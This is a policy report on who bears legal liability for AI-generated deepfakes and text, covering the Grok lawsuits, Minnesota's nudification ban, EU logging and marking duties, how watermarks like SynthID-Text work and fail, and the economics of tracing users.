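In the Harwood complaint, xAI also reported that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests (Brittain, 2026, *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*). xAI presents these figures as evidence that it enforces its rules.

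Critics read the reports differently. The Next Web argues that they show both that xAI's filter works and how much forbidden material people try to make with Grok. Deepfake Watch contrasts the figures with the allegation that xAI sent NCMEC a report without the generated images. In January, Musk wrote on X that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. By July, xAI was citing tens of thousands of reports, though a report can also concern an upload or a blocked request.

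The reports are good evidence that xAI knew people were trying to misuse Grok, since the legal duty to report begins when a company has actual knowledge. They are weaker evidence of fault, because a company that looks for abuse will find more of it than one that doesn't, and a court that treated every report as an admission would punish companies for looking. What xAI did next matters more, but the report totals don't show how long it left accounts open after a first warning or how many forbidden images its system delivered.

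The number of arrests, about one for every 300 reports, is also weak evidence, because several reports can concern one person, some users live abroad, and investigations take time. But the plaintiffs in the second class action offer an explanation less favourable to xAI. They allege that NCMEC found police could not use 90% of xAI's reports because the company left out information about the user. If they prove this, the number of reports will be a poor measure of how much xAI's records helped anyone.

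### Minnesota's ban on the tools

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create certain fake nude images. The law covers realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

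Under Minnesota's ban on AI nudify apps, companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and the people depicted can sue for damages. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) explains that the penalty applies to each unlawful access or download. xAI complained that a company whose users made 100,000 nudified images could owe $50 billion. Under a law like this, a complete log of what users generated wouldn't excuse the company, and the state could use it to count the violations.

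The law also applies when nobody can find the user. But it can affect people who have done nothing wrong, because a company may withdraw a feature to avoid the risk. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota. It argued that the ban restricts free speech and could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire, including an image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. Mike Masnick, a frequent critic of Musk, also thinks the law is too broad (Techdirt, *Judge To xAI*, 2026).

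xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block enforcement while the case continued. He found that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

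Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He also did not decide whether xAI had broken the law or was liable to anyone depicted.

His order kept the law in force for only four weeks, until a federal appeals court suspended enforcement on 2 October for the duration of xAI's appeal. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). So no court had ruled on the constitutional question by then.

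### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs mainly for a different kind of AI, high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its launch and check how it is operating. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, the same minimum China sets for logs on content without a visible label.

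The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify that logs must include prompts or users' names.

A system is high-risk if it serves certain safety functions in regulated products or if its intended use is on the Act's list. The list includes hiring, grading students, credit scoring, policing and border control. General-purpose image, video and text generators aren't on it. Article 50 requires their providers to mark the output, but not to record who requested it.

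A generator can become high-risk through its use. The list of high-risk uses covers systems intended to influence elections, for example. An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can take on the provider's duties, including logging. But neither the supplement seller's advertisement nor Grok's image edits fit any category on the list. The July 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for the listed uses until December 2027.

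If the operator logs the seller's requests, it therefore does so mostly for its own reasons, such as billing, security or catching abuse. Another operator could log much less without breaking Article 12, and the doctor might then be unable to trace the seller.

### The ChatGPT logs in court

Usage records can also help people who are suing the developer. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output data that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

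In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search that sample and produce only the conversations involving the newspapers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang replied that even conversations without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

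The newspapers also wanted the logs so they could answer OpenAI's accusation that the Times had manipulated ChatGPT with deceptive prompts to make it repeat articles. That accusation amounts to blaming the user for the copying. A large random sample of ordinary conversations can test it, because if ChatGPT repeats articles for people who weren't trying to make it do so, OpenAI can't blame the copying on a few hostile prompts.

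xAI could face a similar request. The California plaintiffs could ask for a sample of image requests from January to find out how many users got a forbidden image on the first attempt. If most did, Harwood's persistence would say little about how Grok normally worked. If nearly everyone had to defeat several refusals, xAI's defence would be much stronger. The EU's Product Liability Directive gives claimants another way to obtain a company's records, but only for the kinds of harm it covers.

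### The privacy cost

The ChatGPT orders affected millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. Stein thought they had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the authorities had tapped, because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. But many users presumably expected a deleted conversation to disappear, and they had no practical chance to object before the court ordered OpenAI to keep it.

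Removing names doesn't always make such records anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box. Wang relied on both de-identification and a court order restricting who could see the conversations.

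Tying each output to a person creates further risks. The doctor needs someone to reveal which account made a clip, but a dissident who uses a synthetic voice to avoid recognition needs that information to stay secret. If governments can demand the log, some will use it to help victims and others will use it for censorship. A breach of the company's systems could expose every user at once.

Logs can also hurt the people depicted. An image generator's logs may include both the original photographs and the abusive images, so preserving evidence can mean keeping material that the victim wants destroyed. American law requires companies to keep the contents of their reports to NCMEC for a year. The women and the man suing in San José are using pseudonyms, and xAI tried unsuccessfully to get the judge to overturn the order allowing them to do so.

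EU data protection law generally lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs it for a stated purpose. An operator could reduce the risk by deleting ordinary requests quickly and keeping blocked ones longer. It could also put a random number in the file and separately keep the list linking numbers to accounts, releasing it only under a court order. Strangers then couldn't identify the seller, but the doctor still could. Deleting ordinary requests quickly would help the doctor less, because the operator might delete the record of the request that worked.

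### Users whom no log can reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machine. The developer never receives the user's requests, so it has no log of them. This means the developer can't identify the user, and a victim can't use logs to show that the developer knew about a particular request.

Victims may then focus on the developer's earlier decisions. In the second California class action, the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which makes the open-weight Stable Diffusion models, as a defendant. They allege that it trained early versions on a dataset containing child abuse material and removed safety restrictions from a later release because the stricter version had been less popular. These allegations concern training and release, so the lack of a usage log is not a defense to them.

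Apps built on open models can involve many businesses. Deepfake Watch describes an investigation into "nudify" services by the Indian fact-checking project Decode and the civic technology group Tattle. The investigators found services that combined downloadable models, Chinese software, rented European servers and local payment agents. The payment agent may know more about the customer than the company that trained the model does.

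Companies that run hosted services don't always know who their users are either. If xAI is right about the false identities, its sign-up records contained invented names. Police had arrested Harwood before xAI sued him, so the suit doesn't show that xAI could have identified him from its logs alone.

Even if the records identify the right user, that user may be unable to pay much in damages. xAI can collect on its indemnity only what one man can pay, and the same limit applies to a victim who sues him directly. If the supplement seller's business has closed by the time the doctor wins her case, she may collect nothing from it, so her lawyers have good reason to sue the operator as well.

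## Do the marks work well enough for the law to rely on them?

When no log identifies who made a clip, a mark in the file may be the best remaining evidence of where it came from. But the EU's AI Act requires marks to be reliable only as far as technically feasible, so a company can obey the law even if its mark sometimes fails. How much weight a court can give a mark depends on how often it fails, and on whether the failures hide a company's involvement or wrongly suggest it.

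Current watermarks work best on long passages of ordinary prose and on images that have had only everyday edits. They work poorly on computer code, short statements and text that someone has rewritten. Outsiders know very little about how well the versions that companies use perform.

### How SynthID-Text marks a passage

Google has used SynthID-Text to mark responses from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

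A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" might both be likely. SynthID-Text leaves the model alone and changes only the random pick, in four steps:

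1. The software combines the last few tokens (four in the experiments) with a secret key to get a number called the seed. The same tokens and key always give the same seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a set of scores, each either 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates.
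4. The candidates meet in random pairs. In the first round the candidate with the higher first score wins, in the second round the higher second score wins, and so on, with ties broken at random. The overall winner becomes the next token.

The text therefore ends up with more high-scoring words than chance would produce. To check a passage, a detector with the key works out the scores again and takes their average:

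$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *m* is the number of rounds, and *g* is the score of token *x* under seed *r*. Text by someone who doesn't know the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average somewhat more. If the average passes a chosen threshold, the detector reports a watermark.

The method doesn't favour any word in the long run, because the scores change with the preceding words. With two candidates in each match, every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible seeds. Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

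### Why predictable text carries little signal

The tournament has an effect only when the candidates differ. In a single-round tournament, the winner's expected score is 0.5 if both candidates are the same word. It rises to 0.75 if they are different words, because the winner then scores 0 only when both words do.

When two words are equally likely, the two draws differ half the time, and the average score rises to 0.625. When one word has a 99% probability, the draws differ only about 2% of the time, and the average is 0.505. In general, the expected score is ½ + ¼(1 − Σ*p*²), where *p* is the probability of each word. The score falls back toward ½ as one word's probability approaches 1.

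A watermark can't influence the text where only one token will work, which happens often in computer code, names, dates and quotations. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =". Better models could make this problem worse, since Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word.

The text's length also matters, because the detector needs many scores before an average slightly above 0.5 can be told apart from chance. This is a problem for the law because the harmful part of a text can be very short. The claim that nine in ten patients improved takes up about a dozen words.

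### What outsiders have measured

In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text in September. They couldn't test Claude or Gemini directly, so they used two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

For each of 500 questions, each model wrote one watermarked and one unwatermarked answer from the same random starting point. It then wrote a second unwatermarked answer from a different starting point, to show how much answers vary without a watermark. The researchers did the same with 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

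The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of the prose. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, changed by 0.3% on both models. On Llama, changing the starting point alone moved it by 1.5%. An AI judge rated most pairs a tie and showed almost no preference in the rest. For code, the share of Gemma's programs that passed their tests was 61.4% without the watermark and 61.8% with it. Llama's share fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but probably real drop.

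Detection was much less impressive. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. With full-length answers, watermarked prose scored higher than unwatermarked prose in about 80% of paired comparisons. For code, the figure was 55% on Gemma and 57% on Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell the two versions apart.

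Companies might get better results than these. The detector used a plain average, and Google also distributes a trained detector that may do better. A company could also choose stronger settings, though this would reduce quality somewhat. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check how well a company's watermark works, because no company has released matching outputs from its own system with the watermark on and off. The public tools also give a verdict without the underlying score, and companies don't say whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text. A company might therefore be marking very little of the code its model writes, and a regulator couldn't tell from its public statements.

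The researchers think this evidence would be cheap to provide, so companies that withhold it are choosing to do so. They want companies to release it, and they also want accredited auditors, a common testing method and a shared way to query every company's detector. Companies have one decent reason for caution, since unlimited access to a detector's scores would help people remove the mark. Limiting access to accredited auditors would avoid most of that risk.

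### Anthropic's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic began watermarking the text its new Claude models write. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company did this to comply with the AI Act, and applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Users can't turn it off. Anthropic has since added marks to many older models, but six of them may not carry the text watermark reliably when a developer changes certain settings.

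Anthropic says nobody can use its watermark to find out which user, organisation or conversation a text came from. If so, the mark can link a text to Anthropic's model but not to a user, so on its own it doesn't shift blame from the company. Anthropic also says the watermark doesn't change who is legally responsible for an output. That describes the technology fairly, though a court could still treat a detected mark as evidence.

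Some users didn't believe the assurance about identity, and no outside test can settle the matter. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by which key matched. The text would look the same from outside. Nemecek and colleagues report no evidence that Anthropic does this, but they argue that only an audit of how the company manages its keys could confirm that it doesn't.

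Whether a watermark is anonymous is therefore a design choice. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text watermark that can carry details such as the user, the time or the model version. It fitted 36 bits into 200 tokens, and the detector recovered the whole message 91.7% of the time. A company could use this to put an account number in a few paragraphs of text.

A mark on text also doesn't show who had the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could end up with AI watermarks on their own press releases by having Claude tidy or translate them. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, but when Claude only corrects grammar, nearly all the words remain the writer's and the mark may be too faint to detect.

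Few people can currently check text for the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some businesses. Victims and their lawyers aren't among the examples. The company's free public tool reads the metadata credentials on files but doesn't check text, according to *Check if a file was made with Claude*.

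### Removed and forged marks

Images have more room for a watermark than text does, because software can make tiny changes across thousands of pixels. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. One program adds the watermark after a picture is finished, so the system works with any image generator, and a second program detects it. Google built the watermark to survive everyday changes such as compression. The researchers consider perfect security against deliberate attacks impossible and try to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

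Studies of other image watermarks support that caution. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) cites published attacks that cut detection below 50% for three leading methods. The winning entry in a removal competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 stripped several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. These results don't prove that the same attacks work on SynthID-Image, but a company that told a court its watermark couldn't be removed would struggle to defend that claim.

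Text watermarks usually survive light editing, but having another model reword the passage weakens them substantially, and translation destroys them. One theoretical result shows that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any text watermark that preserves quality. Particular removal tools may still fail. After Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as stripping the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

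Forgery is more worrying for companies because a forged mark can make an innocent company look responsible. Researchers have copied marks from one image to another with some open-source tools, and have forged some earlier text watermarks. Guo and colleagues explain that the text forgeries exploited a lasting preference for certain words. Those attacks therefore don't work on designs like SynthID-Text, which keep word probabilities the same on average, but other attacks target such designs.

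A metadata credential has nearly the opposite strengths. To forge its signature, someone would have to break strong cryptography or steal a key, but the metadata is easy to lose, often by accident, as Gowal and colleagues note.

### Files that contradict themselves

A file can also carry two valid marks that disagree. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI images whose watermark identified them as synthetic while their signed credential described only editing in a photo program. Each mark passed its own checks.

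This is possible because a valid signature doesn't show that the signed statements are true or complete, and the C2PA standard doesn't require signers to mention AI. So the supplement seller might produce a valid credential that doesn't mention AI, and the doctor might respond with a watermark from the same file. A judge who saw only one would get the wrong idea about the clip.

The researchers also tested a simple remedy, checking both marks together for conflicts. This sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The test used only one watermark and certificates the researchers had issued themselves, and nobody tried to defeat the check. It still suggests that courts and platforms should routinely ask for both results.

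### What a mark proves about a company

A missing watermark doesn't clear the video generator's operator, because editing may have destroyed the mark or the detector may have missed it. With text, the passage may also have been too short or too predictable to carry a watermark.

A watermark in the video is good evidence that the operator's system processed it, but does not prove that the system faked the doctor's endorsement. The seller could have made the fake endorsement with one company's tool and replaced the background with another company's. The clip could then contain the second company's watermark even though its model did not generate or alter the doctor's face or voice.

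The same problem arises with text. Suppose the seller writes a web page falsely claiming that nine in ten patients improved, and has Claude translate it into German. The German page carries the watermark, although the seller invented the figure. If Claude had invented the figure and the seller had reworded the page, the watermark might be gone. The detector averages over a whole passage, so it can't show that a particular sentence came from the model.

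When liability depends on who contributed the unlawful part, a court therefore still needs the prompt and the original output, and if anyone has them, it is the company.

Nemecek and colleagues object that a company with a private key calibrates its own detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about the results. A victim suing that company would be relying on it to say whether its own mark is there. A court could order the company to let an independent expert run the detector, but the expert would still need to know how often the detector makes mistakes.

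### When most flags are wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the texts it flags when marked texts are rare. Suppose someone runs a detector on a million texts, and it catches 90% of those that carry a company's mark and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | 1 text in 100 is marked | 1 text in 10,000 is marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 90 |
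| Unmarked texts | 990,000 | 999,900 |
| False flags | 990 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 90% | about 8% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, and only the number of marked texts differs. A platform that scanned everything its users posted for a small AI company's mark could face the situation in the second column, with about eleven false flags for every correct one.

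Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a way to bring such figures into court. They use the likelihood ratio, written Λ, which is the rate of correct flags divided by the rate of false ones. Here it is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900. If *P(H)* is the probability of the claim before anyone sees the test result, the probability afterwards is:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{\Lambda P(H)}{\Lambda P(H)+1-P(H)}$$

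They suggest that a court should admit a result as evidence if the likelihood ratio is at least 10, a threshold they propose themselves. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets no numerical threshold and requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what a party claims it is. The judge or jury then decides how much the item proves.

A ratio of 900 easily passes the proposed threshold in both columns of the table, including the one where 92% of flags are wrong. A jury can therefore infer very little about whether to believe a result from the fact that it was admitted. In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her version is more likely than not. A flag from this detector is enough on its own only if the chance that her version was true was above roughly 1 in 900 before considering the flag. Criminal courts require far more certainty. No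 court sets a percentage for reasonable doubt, but if the standard were 99%, that prior chance would have to be at least about 10%.

A mark is more useful in a lawsuit than in a mass scan because courts rarely start from a random text. Suppose billing records and the seller's own messages already put the probability that he used a certain chatbot at 50%. A flag from the same detector then raises it to 99.9%. But a jury may hear that "the detector is wrong only once in a thousand times" and wrongly conclude that the company has a one in a thousand chance of being innocent, whatever the other evidence shows.

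The detection rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured on prose give a much lower likelihood ratio. At 200 tokens, a 39% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate give a ratio of 39, which still passes the proposed threshold. A positive result would raise a 50% prior probability to about 97.5%, but a 1% prior probability to only 28%.

By the same arithmetic, a missing mark may prove little. If the text was as likely as not to carry the mark and the 90% detector finds nothing, the probability that it did drops to about 9%, which would help the company a good deal. With the 39% detector, it drops only to about 38%. If the seller had a motive to remove the mark, even the 9% figure is far too low, because the 90% detection rate was measured on texts that nobody had tampered with.

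The proposal's procedure for domestic courts also has a technical weakness. Software combines the results of several checks into one score, then divides that score by one minus itself. The result is a true likelihood ratio only if the score is a correct probability calculated from even prior odds. Text of mixed authorship is also hard to assess, because companies set the rate of false flags using text with no watermark. A human article that a model has lightly edited is neither unwatermarked nor fully watermarked, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text.

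### How many generators mark their output

A missing mark is also weak evidence when many generators don't add one. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marks in 19. Companies that ran their own model in their own service added marks most often, in eight of ten cases.

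Most of the marks were metadata, which is easy to lose. Twelve generators used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both. Some watermarks appeared in only part of a system's images. Many services built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs had no detectable watermark, although both developers use watermarks in some of their models. So a developer that builds in a mark can't assume its customers' output will carry it.

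Visible labels were even rarer. Nine of the 50 generators put one on the image, and in five of those, users could remove it by ticking a box or paying. The researchers concluded that only 8% of the generators labelled deepfakes adequately.

These companies weren't breaking the EU's marking rules, which didn't apply until August 2026, and the figures are surely out of date for the largest of them. More than a hundred companies have since signed the marking section of the EU's Code, and Anthropic now marks text that it used to leave unmarked. The small apps are a bigger worry because they were the least likely to add marks in 2025. Of the 40 web and app services for which Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the provider's location, only three had a provider in the EU. A supplement seller who wants an unmarked clip can look for a service that doesn't add marks.

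Marks also have to reach viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its metadata credential intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The test used only one video and predates most of the current rules, but it shows that viewers may not be told a video is AI-generated even when the operator has marked it.

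### Do people disregard a deepfake once they know it is fake?

A fake can influence viewers even when a label reaches them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a video of a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

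Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes) and explained their answers. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. The control group saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession.

| | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
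| Experiment 2 | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| Experiment 3 | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

The warning clearly reduced the video's influence but didn't remove it. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was 2.14 without the warning and 0.62 with it, compared with −0.29 in the control group. The video influenced even some people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to find Carter guilty.

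These answers could have another explanation. Carter is fictional, so participants had no facts about him to compare with the video. Someone could accept that the clip was fake and still guess that, in the story, he took the bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

A larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. In it, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most of them then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false made people think the politician considerably less guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than people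 who had never seen the video did. This case was also fictional, but it is closer to a real smear because the participants had other information about the crash and could have ignored the witness.

The damage may not last. PsyPost reports on a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The viewers' negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week. However, they saw the fakes in an isolated experiment, and a doctor whose clip keeps circulating may recover more slowly.

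Warnings can also do harm when they are wrong or vague. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, people were more likely to think a genuine video was a deepfake if a warning said it was. A general reminder that deepfakes exist didn't change whether people thought the video was fake, but it made them less willing to rely on it, even when it was real. Someone caught on camera could use that doubt to dismiss a genuine recording.

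These experiments weaken the argument that a label cancels the harm to the person shown. The specific warnings all called the video a deepfake and explained the word, so they were plainer than the letters "AI" in a corner. If some viewers still think worse of a person after such a warning, a court shouldn't assume that a small icon protected the doctor's reputation. The operator could still use the results to argue for lower damages, because the warnings did reduce the effect.

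They help the buyers less, because a buyer who knew the endorsement was fake would struggle to persuade a court that she had been misled, even if it had influenced her.

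## Who should bear responsibility once content can be traced?

If marks and logs usually let the doctor find the supplement seller, the operator of the video generator could tell her to sue him instead. Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of argument for decades, mostly in disputes about employers, accountants and internet services. Their work supports the operator only where victims can reach the seller, he can afford to pay them, and the prospect of paying would have deterred him.

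### Why make anyone except the wrongdoer pay?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. For the fake endorsement, that is the seller, who can avoid the harm at no cost by not making the clip, while the operator has to pay for filters and staff. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) accept this reasoning in principle but argue that it often fails online because wrongdoers hide, live abroad or have too little money to pay damages.

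*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) describes when the law can safely leave liability with the wrongdoer alone. Victims must be able to identify him, he must have enough money to pay them, and he must be able to contract with others over who takes which precautions. If a delivery driver meets all these conditions, his contract with the retailer will settle who inspects the van, whichever of them the law holds liable. If he has no money, the retailer benefits from leaving liability with him, because victims can't collect damages from him. An operator whose terms make its users responsible for everything benefits in the same way when those users are poor.

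When the law cannot reach the wrongdoers, Lichtman and Posner see two reasons to consider holding someone else liable. First, that party may be well placed to detect or stop the wrong, as an employer is when it trains and monitors its drivers. Second, liability makes a business count the harm as a cost when it sets its prices, even if no precaution would help. For example, if one clip in a million does $100,000 of harm, full liability adds ten cents to the cost of each clip.

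These reasons don't always justify liability. A telephone company could detect crank calls by studying calling patterns, but Lichtman and Posner doubt that it should be liable for them, because the monitoring would invade privacy and disrupt honest calls.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they didn't commit but might have prevented. Zi (2020), in *Comparative Perspectives on Gatekeeper Regulation under Chinese Securities Law*, quotes a definition of gatekeepers as parties who can prevent misconduct "by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". The operator fits this definition because it can refuse to make the clip. But Kraakman also wanted gatekeepers to be able to stop misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. The seller could try a service with no safeguards or run an open-weight model himself, so a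 refusal might only change which tool he uses.

Spier and Van Loo find the case for liability strongest when the victims are bystanders, because a business has much less commercial reason to protect strangers than to protect its customers. The buyers are customers of the social network, though the doctor may not be. Both the buyers and the doctor are strangers to the company running the generator, whose paying subscriber is the seller.

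Spier and Van Loo leave aside harm that a platform causes on its own, which they call the easy economic case for liability. If the model invented the claim that nine in ten patients improved, its operator is much closer to that case than a network that only stores a post.

### What tracing changes

Some invented numbers show how much difference tracing makes. Suppose a clip does $100,000 of harm, and the person who made it has $20,000.

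Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. To someone with $30,000, an accident that costs $100,000 is no worse than one that costs $30,000, because he loses everything either way. The user's expected payment is therefore:

$$E = q \times \min(A, H)$$

Here *q* is the chance that a court holds the user liable, *A* is what he owns and *H* is the harm.

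If marks and logs raise *q* from 5% to 60%, the expected payment rises from $1,000 to $12,000. A user who would gain $5,000 from the clip no longer profits from making it, so tracing prevents the harm. A user who would gain $15,000 still profits, so he makes the clip, and his victim can expect to recover only $12,000 of her $100,000 loss.

Now suppose the operator has a safeguard, such as a consent check, that costs it $5,000 for each such clip it prevents. Even if the user's $15,000 gain from the fraud counts as a benefit to society, preventing the clip leaves society $80,000 better off after the cost of the safeguard. If some of the users whom the operator refuses go elsewhere, the cost per clip prevented rises, but the safeguard remains worthwhile (ignoring the users' gains) until 95% of them do. Yet an operator that faces no liability has little financial reason to spend the $5,000, because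 other people bear the harm.

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes two problems that many economists had treated as one: defendants may escape liability, or they may have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Tracing helps with the first problem by increasing the share of the harm that defendants pay on average, but it can't make them pay more than they have. Suppose a user has $20,000 and would gain $25,000 from a harmful clip. Even if the victim could trace every clip, the threat of damages wouldn't deter this user, who would never expect to pay more than $20,000.

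Courts can make up for a low chance of liability by awarding more than the harm. If the chance is 60%, an award of about $167,000 would bring the expected payment up to $100,000, but only if the defendant could pay it in full.

The operator's best argument is that prison can deter people who have little money to lose, and that tracing makes a conviction more likely. Someone willing to risk $20,000 for a gain of $15,000 might not risk prison for it. Shavell includes criminal liability among the remedies for this problem, though he notes that imposing it is costly for society. Criminal liability also doesn't compensate the doctor, and a private maker with a grudge may not weigh the risk of prison at all.

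### A business that can pay

Suppose instead that the user is an established supplement business with $500,000, and the harm is still $100,000.

| Chance of being held liable | Expected payment, user with $20,000 | Expected payment, business with $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 60% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 100% | $20,000 | $100,000 |

With tracing, the business would lose money on average even if the clip earned it $50,000. If the clip would earn $80,000, a court could deter the business with a larger award, because it has the money to pay.

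The operator's safeguard may then stop being worthwhile. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year and would prevent 100 clips a year if nobody could trace the users, at a cost of $5,000 per clip. If tracing already deters 90 of those clips, the safeguard prevents the other ten at $50,000 each, which is still less than the harm each clip causes. If tracing deters 98, preventing the last two costs $250,000 each, and the operator should spend the money on something else.

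The operator and the business can also divide the risk by contract, as the driver and the retailer can. A promise to cover the operator's losses, like the one in xAI's terms of service, is worth far more from a company with $500,000 than from a user with $20,000. Tracing therefore weakens the case for developer liability more in services sold to established businesses than in cheap services open to anyone with an email address.

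### The case for a provenance safe harbour

A provenance safe harbour would protect a company from some or all claims over its output if the company marked that output and kept the required records. Much of the argument for one comes from older debates about websites.

Perry and Zarsky (2015), in *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?*, compare ways of dividing liability between anonymous speakers and the websites that host their posts. If only the speaker is liable, many victims can't find anyone to sue. If only the website is liable, it has to monitor a huge number of harmless posts to catch a few defamatory ones, and will probably delete too much. If both are liable, society may pay for both monitoring and tracing.

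One proposal, "residual indirect liability", would make the speaker alone liable unless the victim can't reasonably reach him, in which case the website would be liable. England's Defamation Act 2013 is similar. If a victim complains about a statement and can't identify who posted it, the website can keep its defence by supplying the poster's contact details or removing the post.

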